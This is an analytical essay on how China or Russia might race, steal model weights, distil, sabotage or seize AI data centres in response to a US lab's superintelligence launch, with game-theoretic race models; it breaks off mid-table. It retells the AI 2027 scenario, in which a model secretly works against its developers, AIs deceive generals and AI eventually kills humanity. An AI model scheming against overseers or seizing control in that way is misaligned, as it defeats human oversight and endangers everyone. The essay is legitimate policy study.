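# How a rival state might seize or copy a leading lab's AI: racing, theft, attack and nationalisation

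## The scenario and its premises

One scenario recurs in debates about AI and national security. A US company is about to launch an AI system far more capable than any before it, and a rival state, usually China and sometimes Russia, learns of the plan. The rival could speed up its own programme, steal, copy or sabotage the system, attack the buildings that house it, or try to negotiate. People who raise the scenario often have a domestic policy in mind, such as government ownership of the leading laboratories or a faster launch.

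Sam Harris (2016), a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave a well-known early version of the scenario in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at the TEDSummit conference that June. He asked how "the Russians or the Chinese" would react to news that a Silicon Valley company was about to launch a superintelligent AI. He said such a machine could wage war "with unprecedented power" and the contest would be "winner-take-all". A six-month lead would mean being "500,000 years ahead, at a minimum", he said, and even rumours of a breakthrough could make our species "go berserk".

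The figure of 500,000 years comes from a calculation earlier in the talk. Harris supposes that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week, and a little over 500,000 years in 26 weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only thinking. Research also requires running experiments, and war requires building weapons, and a million-fold increase in thinking speed would not speed up either by the same amount. The figure is better read as an upper limit on the head start than as an estimate of it.

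Retellings tend to leave out two details. Harris asked his question about what he called the best case, where the machine "behaves exactly as intended", so the danger at that point in the talk comes from other people, not the machine. He also never said what the Russians or the Chinese would do. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the think tank the Future of Life Institute, added that states that see themselves in an arms race could have strong incentives to build the system first, or to attack whoever is about to succeed. Harris proposed a "Manhattan Project" to work out how to avoid an arms race and make the machine safe, not to build the machine, which he thought would happen anyway.

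### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on the numbers it learns in training, called its *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without help from the laboratory that made it. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train and run AI, mostly supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Weights are stored as a file that anyone with access can copy very easily, whereas compute requires buildings, chips and electricity. Much of the disagreement about theft is over which of the two is scarcer.

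A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in almost every domain. Harris asked about superintelligence, but many later arguments start from AGI and rest on the assumption that superintelligence would soon follow, because AGI could do AI research and improve its own successors. This assumption about the speed of automated research needs its own evidence.

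A *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A *first-mover advantage* is the lasting power a state would gain by getting AGI or superintelligence first. The two are easily confused, as in Harris's argument about a six-month lead. If the follower reaches the same capability six months later and nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime, the leader had a lead but no first-mover advantage.

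### Five premises

As an argument, the scenario needs all of the following.

1. **The system gives its owner overwhelming power.** This includes the assumption that the system obeys its owner, which Harris granted for the sake of argument. See "What a stolen or copied model is worth" and, on obedience, "Rushed deployment".
2. **A small lead is enough.** Some months in front must let the leader do something that the follower cannot later undo. See "Why fear of losing makes states race, and how copying changes the sums".
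3. **The rival finds out in time.** It has to learn what the laboratory has, and how close the launch is, while it can still change the result. See "Stealing the weights, and how well laboratories guard them" for what spies can reach, and "Sabotage, military attack and the seizure of data centres" for what an attacker would need to know.
4. **The rival believes that the system gives overwhelming power and that a small lead is enough.** See "What China and Russia want from advanced AI".
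5. **The rival can act.** It needs a theft, a copy or an attack that would work. The sections on stealing weights, on copying a model through its answers and on sabotage each take one route.

A rival state's response depends on how powerful it believes the AI is, and it could overestimate or underestimate that power. It might go to war over a system that would never have given anyone control of the world. Or its leaders might mistake a decisive system for better office software and take no unusual action until it was too late.

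Witnesses before the US Congress disagree about what China believes. Mark Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States is in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. If Chan is right, China is not racing towards superintelligence as a matter of state policy, though that could change quickly after a launch that frightened Beijing.

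Timing limits the cases in which the argument applies. The shorter the lead needed, the less time the rival has to discover it, decide how to respond and prepare, yet operations against a well-guarded target can take years. If the rival is only weeks behind, it may do better to keep working than to risk a war. The scenario is most dangerous when the rival is too far behind to catch up through its own research but has enough warning to attempt theft or an attack.

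The five premises also do not justify any policy by themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, for instance, predicted a government-led AGI project from similar premises, but that prediction needs its own defence.

### AI 2027

Harris did not describe the middle of the story. The best-known attempt to do so is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance. Harris interviewed Kokotajlo about it in June 2025, in *Countdown to Superintelligence*.

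The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership starts to merge the country's AI research into one national effort and considers stealing OpenBrain's weights. It expects only one chance, since OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. It must choose between stealing a good model now and waiting for a better one that might by then be too well defended to steal.

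In the scenario, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, in February 2027. Russia also tries but fails because it put too little effort into infiltration beforehand. A monitoring system detects the Chinese theft, OpenBrain tells the White House, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage China's DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has already gathered 40% of its AI compute at a site with no outside connections. The US and China both move military forces around Taiwan.

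Even with stolen weights, DeepCent is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace by August 2027, mainly because it has less compute. Both governments are drawing up more aggressive plans. The Pentagon is preparing options for strikes on Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80% of American AI chips.

OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they ask the company to stop using it. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. China, by now three months behind and also afraid of its own systems, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. Each country's AI persuades its generals that the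 other side is building terrible weapons. Both militaries give AI more and more control, and in 2030 the AI kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its compute, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of officials and executives.

Like Harris's talk, the story assumes that AI brings overwhelming power, but it does not assume that the machine obeys. It also assumes much slower progress. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster because experiments still need compute. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth 25 years of ordinary algorithmic research. Whether that would be decisive is open to argument, though it might well be, while it is hard to argue about a lead of 500,000 years, the figure in Harris's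 talk.

AI 2027 gave its goal as "predictive accuracy" and said it was not recommending either ending. Its authors were less confident about the later parts of the scenario. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI begins to accelerate AI research, and they thought it plausible that the year's progress could be up to about five times slower or faster than they depicted. From October 2027 they were guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they likened to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. They kept the same level of concrete detail because they thought a vague story would be worth much less. The vote, the refused treaty and everything after them are therefore best read as illustration, even though the authors found the race ending the most plausible.

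*AI 2027* places AGI in 2027, the year its team thought single most likely, though their median estimates were later. Co-author Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter. The same group's *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July, is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

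The theft is part of the forecast, and its supporting paper is Dean's (2025) *Security Forecast*, which relied partly on polls at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from a US company before 2030, and two disagreed. In January 2025, ten respondents put the chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month at 46.9%. These groups are small, and people who attend such workshops may be more likely than most to expect a theft.

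Much of the plot depends on the second number. Dean adjusted it slightly upwards and had Washington find out, which leads to the retaliation, the forces around Taiwan and the military's arrival at OpenBrain. By the respondents' own odds, it was slightly more likely that nobody would notice for at least a month. America would then go on acting as though it had a lead that it had already lost. Retaliation also achieves little early on in Dean's figures. American sabotage slows DeepCent by 3% in April 2027, and by 40% only in December, once American AI is much better at hacking than China's.

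### What "getting the system" can mean

In loose versions of the scenario, China might "get" the AI, which could mean taking the weights, imitating the model or seizing the machines. These differ in what the rival gains and what the owner loses.

A rival that steals the weights has the laboratory's model as it stood on the day of the theft. Dean expected the weights of a frontier model to reach about 8 terabytes by December 2026, which is a lot to move across a network unnoticed but would fit on one large hard drive. The laboratory keeps its own copy and continues to improve it, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain has a better model within about a month. The rival gets no chips from the theft, so how much it can use the model depends on the compute it already has.

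Imitation produces a different model that behaves like the original. One method is *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In testimony to the Senate, Helen Toner, interim director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited recent "distillation attacks" by Chinese firms on leading American companies (CSET, 2026). A rival can also build its own model from the laboratory's methods, which it might learn from published papers, staff it hires or spies. Many secret methods are short enough to pass on in conversation. Distillation needs the model's answers, which outsiders don't yet have when a company is only about to deploy its system, as in Harris's question. This route therefore mostly opens after the launch, which may be too late on the scenario's own terms.

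Seizing the machines means taking physical control of data centres, or of the factories that make their chips. This deprives the owner of them, which copying a file does not. It would be an act of war by a foreign state, but a government can do something similar at home by law. In *AI 2027*, the White House plans to take the data centres of trailing US companies and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead comes under threat. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. A rival that cares only about not losing could take the easier option of wrecking the machines. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance, relies on that threat.

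## What China and Russia want from advanced AI

The scenario depends on a rival whose leaders believe that whoever builds the system first wins everything. China's leaders have not acted as one would expect if they believed this. At a think-tank event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that in Xi Jinping's place he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable", and he asked why AI had not already destabilised relations more. The panel mostly did not address the question. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, interpreted the exchange as a sign that the two countries are far apart on AI policy, with Beijing putting adoption ahead of AGI.

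### Beijing's stated aims

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four interpretations and settles on a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. CNAS concluded that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

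Chinese official documents are mostly about using AI. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the government promises to extend "AI+", its programme for putting AI into manufacturing, research and the rest of the economy. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article on the competitive landscape in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) reports that the Central Committee wants China to seize the "commanding heights in AI industrial applications". Yu, who heads a state research institute, also ties AI to "winning strategic initiative" and to national rejuvenation. Yu is describing a contest, but a country wins a contest over applications by using AI in a great many industries rather than through a single launch.

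*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang 杨, 2026), an essay in another Party magazine, goes further. It describes AI as neither mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and warns that myths about AI could well lead to strategic misjudgement. On this view, AI is an unusually good tool of production. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. A country that electrifies six months after its rival loses about six months of the benefits but keeps its independence, so anyone who thinks of AI this way has little reason to start a war over a rival's launch.

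Chinese leaders still take AI seriously. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of a dozen experts interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), called it "far and away the technology they care the most about". But he said that China's political leaders, unlike American officials and engineers, have not been in the habit of asking after every new result whether AGI is close.

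China analyst Matthew Johnson argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that AGI is a top priority in the Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. Success would close the gap with American firms and let the Party decide how the resulting systems are aligned, deployed and exported. One piece of evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. The Wire China, by contrast, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its top leaders have not yet made it a national target.

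The two sides are partly arguing about different things. State funding for an AGI institute shows that officials want AGI, but a government can want a technology very much and still be content to get it second. The scenario requires officials to think that the first country to get AGI will rule the others, and the funding does not show that they think this.

How much Chinese researchers worry about falling behind may also depend on the kind of AGI they have in mind. *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) documents state support for "embodied" AI, which learns through robots, drones and other machines, both as a business and as a path to AGI. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab contrasts this with the American picture of a sudden intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Robots have to be built,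 and they can learn only as fast as events happen in the physical world. Someone who expects AGI to come this way would expect leads to open slowly and visibly, and would see less danger in being a few months behind. Qian adds that each country imagines the AGI that suits what it already has (robotics supply chains in China, chips in America), so neither may recognise what the other is building.

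The strongest sign that official Chinese thinking is changing came on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, a *Qiushi* article on global AI governance, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival, but it does not call for slowing AI development. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers interpret "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and others may see the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

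Qing Yuan treats the intelligence explosion purely as a hazard, and the passage does not suggest that whoever sets it off would benefit. Official media had published similarly cautious views before. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first.

Documents like these are good evidence of what the Party wants officials and foreigners to hear, but weaker evidence of what a few leaders think in private. A government with a secret crash programme would probably publish much the same documents. But a large programme needs chips, electricity and people, and the many officials who would have to supply them take their instructions from documents like these.

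### What Chinese companies want

Company founders are more ambitious than the planners. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that Thompson cites. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading laboratory, has the same goal. He added that other firms talk on earnings calls about unleashing *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, calls recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and also a source of new risks to human oversight. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

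Some of this is salesmanship, since founders who need capital have every reason to describe ambitious goals. Alibaba's $53 billion also looks modest beside the AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026, which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts at $650 billion. But it would be a mistake to dismiss it all, because Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without people.

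jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled": they expect human-level AI and want to build it, but do not have the same conviction about superintelligence. If that is right, they lack the belief that does most of the work in Harris's version of the story. Chorzempa thinks they see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and borrow the solutions. A firm with that strategy is better off if the American laboratories keep going.

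*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Alibaba's roadmap as evidence against a US moratorium on superintelligence, which it said would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That argument holds only if the Chinese state shares Alibaba's goal, or at least benefits from it, and the roadmap alone cannot establish either.

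### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score, then counts the months between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it.

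The estimate is almost a year old, and the spread is too wide to rely on the exact average. It also compares models that outsiders can test, while the scenario is about a system that its laboratory has not yet launched. When the rival has to decide, the real lead could be longer than any published figure by however long the laboratory has held the system back. The estimate is also based on benchmark scores, and a country that trails by seven months in models may trail by much more in compute.

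Yu is more flattering, writing that leading Chinese firms often catch up with or overtake key technologies within one or two "iteration cycles", and that these cycles have shrunk from months to weeks. This doesn't show that China is only weeks behind overall, because the claim concerns particular technologies, and matching one technique is easier than matching a whole model. Yang writes more frankly that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and has grown used to "follower-style" innovation, improving on approaches that Western researchers pioneered.

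China's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the scenario. Its lag of around seven months is close to Harris's six, so if such a lead is decisive, China is already in serious trouble. Its leaders have not acted as if it were. Either they reject the premise, they expect to close the gap before it matters, or they think the available remedies are worse than the lag. Their public documents best fit the first two explanations.

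### Russia

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin gave this scenario its most famous slogan when he told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". People who quote the line often leave out what he said next, which was that it would be undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia led it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. The remark shows that the idea of a winner-take-all contest had reached the Kremlin. But it is weak evidence of Russian policy nine years later, and his government has not spent as much on AI as that idea would justify.

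Russia could not easily have built a frontier model either. Its best-known language models come from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, a search company, and neither has been a contender at the frontier. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies cut off legal sales of advanced chips, and Russia's own chip plants were many generations behind Taiwan's. Smugglers can bring in some chips, but a frontier training run needs enormous numbers of them. Most writing on AI rivalry therefore leaves Russia out. For example, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* casts the United States as leader and China as saboteur for simplicity, but notes that the same logic holds for any pair of rivals.

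That logic may apply more strongly to a weak state. Suppose a government believes the winner takes all and gives its own programme a 1% chance of finishing first. Doubling the budget might raise this to 2%. An operation with a 10% chance of stopping the leader would do ten times as much to prevent a foreign victory, and it would probably cost far less than a data centre. But the government would also have to account for retaliation, which could be severe. Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it, and a delay helps only a state that can use the extra time.

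Russia would gain most by using the time to bargain. It can offer restraint, and its nuclear arsenal gives other governments a reason to listen. Stealing a model would help it less, because it has few chips to run one on.

A nuclear state that feared an AI-assisted first strike could also hand more of its nuclear decision-making to machines, an option that popular versions of the scenario miss. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the leadership. Automating the decision would make everyone less safe, even if the state never stole or attacked anything.

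All this depends on Russian leaders believing Putin's slogan. If they see AI as being like electricity, they can download the open Chinese models and use those.

### When the belief is wrong

Roussel and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model includes a winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. The lower the advantage, the more room there is for a pause that both states would keep to out of self-interest. But each government acts on what its leaders believe the advantage to be, so if both wrongly believe it is 1, they will race as hard as if it were.

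There are good reasons to think that 1 is too high. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks and do so more cheaply than by other means. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", and says that nuclear security experts have a very hard time accepting that it could leave a nuclear power helpless. He also reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, it is all over. Chinese officials could worry about that statement even if they disagree with it, because Bessent might mean it.

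American talk of a race could create the rival it describes. Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn Washington against provoking it. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants the United States to keep a commanding lead, by asking how China would react if the United States got one. CNAS describes a China without a fixed goal, yet advises Washington to plan for stopping or stealing a Chinese AGI. A planner in Beijing who read that advice could reasonably conclude that the Americans think AGI is worth fighting for.

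Actions probably influence China more than slogans do. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Qing Yuan complains that "individual countries" have treated AI as a security matter and a tool, repeatedly imposed export controls and reduced trust between the major powers. Yang argues that such pressure often stimulates innovation and could free China from its reliance on Western methods. Both writers have an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that a country that cannot count on buying chips will put more effort into making them, whatever it thinks about AGI.

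In 2017, years before American officials worried about AGI, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese founders have also had their own reasons to want AGI. American rhetoric is therefore not the only reason China is competing, but it could plausibly change the narrower belief that coming second would be a catastrophe.

For now, scepticism about superintelligence may be holding both governments back from war. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads them to neglect the danger of losing control. They expect this restraint to weaken if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, an idea Chinese officials would have read about in their own Party's journal.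 Leaders might then risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba.

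## Why fear of losing makes states race, and how copying changes the sums

A government may join a race to superintelligence even if it believes the race could end in disaster. It may fear losing more than it fears the disaster, or it may expect its rival to race regardless and see no point in holding back alone. A government with only the second motive would stop if it were confident that its rival had stopped. Several groups have built game-theoretic models that separate these motives. The models use arbitrary units of value, so their results are not forecasts, but they show which assumption produces which conclusion.

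### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later authors keep returning to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Luck decides each team's capability, and the team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

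Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners on safety. At *µ* = 1, the least capable team possible could match the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other kept all of its own.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, that is 1/*n* of all cases. Gain and loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*). Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with *µ* = 1 choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

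If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3 without being overtaken, because the runner-up would have to drop all its precautions just to draw level. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster, and a team that regards defeat as no better than disaster would take that chance. If *µ* is also 1, the average lead is one third, so the average safety is one third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

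The formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about the gap between them, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows the race is close can see that a small cut in safety might change who wins, while a team that doesn't know the gap has to assume it probably won't. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. With five enemy teams instead of two, all ignorant of the gap, the 50% in the first row becomes 80%.

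The percentages depend on the chosen values of *e* and *µ*, which nobody has measured for the United States and China. The model also uses a single number, *e*, to weigh defeat against disaster, so a team that thought human extinction far worse than defeat would have an *e* near 0 and would take few risks. The teams choose their level of safety once, with no chance to watch each other and respond.

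### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that are developing a dangerous technology and can stop for good at any moment. When the risk is high relative to the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before the point where the proportional gain in profit from developing for another instant no longer exceeds the risk of disaster in that instant. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

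Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous because a competitor that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find a benefit in a different kind of information, since a competitor that knows its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. A spy who brings home only a rival's test scores has supplied the dangerous kind, which shows how close the rival is but not whether it has stopped. Even good monitoring can backfire, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. When the firms only half trust each other, faster detection can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and restore it only once detection is very fast.

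The same economists modelled reversible slowdowns in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and danger begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing is. If firms can hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them, pacing becomes harder to sustain. The longer the lag before deployment, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival reacts. The model covers firms, but the economists think its results might also apply to the United States and China. An unlaunched system in a US laboratory is a hidden capability of this kind, so the scenario begins under the conditions in which restraint is hardest.

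A laboratory that warns the world about a hazardous capability also reveals that it has advanced far enough to find one. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how such a warning can prompt a rival to bring forward its next investment. In the model, the most advanced laboratories, which have the most to lose from pursuit, keep quiet more often. Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident on balance, provided that preventing the accident is the laboratory's only reason for giving them.

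### When disaster costs more than victory is worth

Roussel and colleagues' model of racing and pausing, which appeared in the discussion of mistaken beliefs, separates the harm of disaster from the harm of defeat. It uses four variables to describe the two states' situation. The *capability gap*, Δ, is the front-runner's lead over the laggard. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, falls on both states and can exceed 1. *Technological uncertainty*, σ, measures how much the order in which the states reach superintelligence depends on luck rather than capability.

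A state that races wins more often, but its victory ends in catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions, and if it wins, its victory is safe. The four variables determine which of four "worlds" the states end up in.

| World | What the front-runner does | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Preemption | Races | Races |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to, otherwise races | Pauses if it expects the front-runner to, otherwise races |
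| Subversion | Pauses | Races |

Preemption is most common when the two states are nearly level. When they are equal, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give Preemption for *C* below about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above 8.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because states are less tempted to sprint when sprinting may not decide the race.

Subversion comes closest to the case of a rival that has fallen behind. With σ = 0.1 again and a gap of 0.2, the front-runner wins 88% of the time if both states behave alike. If it pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. For *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a little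 experimental support to the idea that the state behind takes the risks. It found that race position and the opponent's behaviour both influenced how much risk players accepted. But those findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game in which players' risks endangered only themselves, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, but the figure in the model should be the *extra* danger from racing, because the model treats a paused project as perfectly safe. If careful development carried a 10% risk and racing 15%, the argument for pausing would be much weaker.

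Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes as evidence that people's estimates of *C* are rising. Most of this evidence is Western and is weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing think, though the *Qiushi* article of November 2026 is a sign that views there are changing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that is based on the paper, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing.

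### A worked example

A simplified version of the model shows the effect of copying. The example is not from Roussel and colleagues, and its numbers are illustrative. Two equal states each choose to race or pause.

- If both do the same, each wins half the time. A lone racer wins 90% of the time.
- A racer's victory ends in catastrophe 15% of the time. A pauser's victory is always safe.
- Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner 0, and a catastrophe −*C* to both.

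If both pause, each state wins safely half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

A lone racer wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, so its expected payoff is 0.765 − 0.135*C*. The state that paused wins with probability 0.1 but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.1 − 0.135*C*.

If both states race, the winning AI is certain to be one built in a race, so the risk of catastrophe is the full 15%. Each state has a 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 chance of winning safely, and its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

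| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| **Race** | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better if 0.765 − 0.135*C* > 0.5, which means *C* < 0.265/0.135, or about 2. Against a rival that races, racing is better if 0.425 − 0.15*C* > 0.1 − 0.135*C*, which means *C* < 0.325/0.015, or about 22.

So each state races regardless of what the other does if *C* is below about 2, and pauses regardless if *C* is above about 22. Between those values, each state wants to do what the other does, so they face a coordination problem.

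The band is wide because most of the danger is already present once a rival is racing. Joining in raises the total risk of catastrophe only from 13.5% to 15%, but it raises the state's own chance of coming first from 10% to 50%. Holding back mainly makes it more likely that somebody else wins. Fear of losing can therefore lead a government to race even if it thinks a catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as victory would be good.

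Now let the loser copy the winner's system, provided that the winner has kept control of it, and suppose that the copy is worth 0.5. Each payoff rises by half the probability of losing to a safe winner:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.1 + 0.3825 − 0.135*C* = 0.4825 − 0.135*C* |
| **Race** | 0.765 + 0.05 − 0.135*C* = 0.815 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 + 0.2125 − 0.15*C* = 0.6375 − 0.15*C* |

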